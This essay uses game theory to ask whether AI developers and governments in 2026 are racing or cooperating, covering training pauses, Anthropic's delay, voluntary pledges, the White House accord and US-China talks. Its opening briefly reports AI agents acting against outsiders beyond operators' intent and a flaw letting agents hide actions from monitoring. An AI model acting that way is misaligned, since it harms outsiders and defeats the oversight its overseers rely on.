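During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took actions against outsiders that their operators had not intended. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

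Such pauses may not count against racing as a dominant strategy, because AISI did much the same without being in a race. It has no products to sell or rivals to reassure. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, like AISI, resumed after improving its own security, and it didn't wait for another company to slow down. The simplest explanation is that both thought it too dangerous to continue until they had fixed the problem.

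Liability may also give a company a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do, if it expects to pay for the damage its agents cause. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

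Outsiders also have to rely partly on OpenAI's word that it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January is harder to explain as a fix for something that had already gone wrong. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said it was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, who could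 otherwise have worked on making its models more capable, to safety and security work.

Meanwhile, at least one rival was moving ahead. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited AI's ability to improve itself for a leap in its Gemini models. If Anthropic really lost ground in the race because of the delay, the delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will hold back alone for a while. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader might hold back because the risk is high or because it hopes a rival will reciprocate.

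Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* offers a commercial explanation. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and released new models ten days before the listing. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, and nobody outside the company could check the original date.

The listing explains the essay's timing better than it explains the delay. Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts. But better protection against theft may have been worth some delay even if every rival kept racing.

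Anthropic has also stopped making its new frontier models generally available until it improves its safeguards against misuse. This may protect the public, but it could lengthen the lag that makes secret racing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

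### Offers to slow down together

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same.

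That exchange looks like a stag hunt in which one player reassures another. Evaluators could also shorten the time a company can race in secret. By the end of November, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't let evaluators see everything employees can, partly to protect intellectual property. If he is right, the companies kept the easier part of the promise and withheld access where it might help a competitor.

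The pledges may also have been good for business. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because job candidates, and sometimes customers, prefer companies that have them. Cooperation could be the dominant choice for such practices, because a company that adopts them gets a private reward. It is much less clear that a company would be rewarded this way for falling six months behind.

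After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help build better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make all companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would behave like this, accepting a long wait only if its rivals had to wait too. A developer in a deadlock wouldn't ask for the law, because it would rather have no one wait than have everyone wait.

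But a developer might also want the law in order to burden smaller competitors, as Sacks suspects. Baker Botts reports a similar warning from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The law Amodei describes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups but not a new company trying to catch up.

Anthropic's private lobbying also makes its public position harder to interpret. According to Tech Trenches, the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress before Amodei published his essay. Under the draft, the government could have asked a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's essay argues that states should be free to go further in most areas.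 The company may have changed its mind, or it may have drafted a bill it thought could pass.

No group of companies has yet agreed to limit how fast it develops AI. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, so companies in a stag hunt might be unable to make the agreement they want. The lack of an agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that each company prefers to race.

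### Meta's dissent and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, didn't join the September calls for a slowdown. That month, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. He may think that each company has enough reason to be careful without an agreement, which would make cooperation the dominant strategy. Or Meta may be in a deadlock because it expects to gain more from catching up than from a joint slowdown.

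In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit those two better than it would suit Meta. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm races to catch up even when both firms are following the cooperative strategy, so Meta's refusal wouldn't prove that cooperation had failed.

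In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and calling for researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This more worried tone may reflect a change in the company's view or only Wang's own.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

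None of these promises limits how fast a company develops AI, so a company could keep them all and still race. Signing the accord is therefore consistent with all five games. Signing also let the companies look responsible, and they may have hoped it would help them avoid stricter rules.

In December the companies in the accord agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also supposed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Missing these deadlines would suggest that they don't consider even easy forms of cooperation worth the trouble, but meeting them wouldn't show whether they would accept a slower pace.

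Amodei welcomed the accord but also wants a law. According to InfoCom, he argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public. If he is right, the companies could be in a stag hunt even though they all fear the disaster, as in the earlier example where one racer caused the full loss.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage includes a limit on AI development.

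US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would advance their dialogue on AI at a November meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

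Two governments can benefit from warning each other about accidents even if they are in a deadlock over the race. The incident channel is therefore useful but is weak evidence of which game they are in. The military understanding requires more of them, because a state that let machines decide might be able to act faster than its enemy. But neither side has said how it would check the other, and both leaders had diplomatic reasons to leave a summit with something to announce.

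US officials' statements about a slowdown point to a race. According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, this suggests that he would want to race even if China held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, argued instead that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing. This argument concerns the fear gap, so it fits a stag hunt just as well. Politicians also have domestic reasons to talk about winning.

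The United States and China may not agree on what counts as cooperation. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thinks a secure lead would let American companies be careful. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Beijing can therefore interpret a measure as racing even when Washington sees it as preparation for a slowdown.

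### Why a few choices can't settle which game it is

A developer's actions depend on its payoffs and its beliefs, and outsiders can't observe either directly. A developer that races may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may be in a stag hunt and not trust its rival enough to cooperate.

Suppose an observer considers a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally likely. She expects a developer to race for a whole year with 95% probability in the prisoner's dilemma and 80% in the stag hunt, where distrust is common. If she then sees one developer race for a year, her probability that the game is a prisoner's dilemma rises only from 50% to 54%. Seeing four developers race independently would raise it to 67%, but real developers watch and react to each other, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

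These probabilities are invented, but most of what developers did in 2026 is weak evidence because both explanations predict it almost equally well. The public also learns mainly about the choices that companies announce, so an observer may count a delayed training run and miss one carried out in secret.

A company's choices may not reveal a single set of preferences. Its founders, employees and shareholders can disagree about the risk, and a decision may reflect who had more influence at the time. Its preferences could also depend on the length of the slowdown. A company might wait 14 days even if others did not, which would fit cooperation dominance. It might wait 90 days only if others did, which would fit a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and refuse to wait a year under any agreement, which would fit a deadlock.

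The most useful observation would be what a developer does after evaluators have confirmed that all its main rivals have slowed down. If it stays slow when it could speed up without being caught, that would be good evidence that R is greater than T. A developer that stays slow only while evaluators are watching may still be in a prisoner's dilemma and be cooperating because it fears retaliation.
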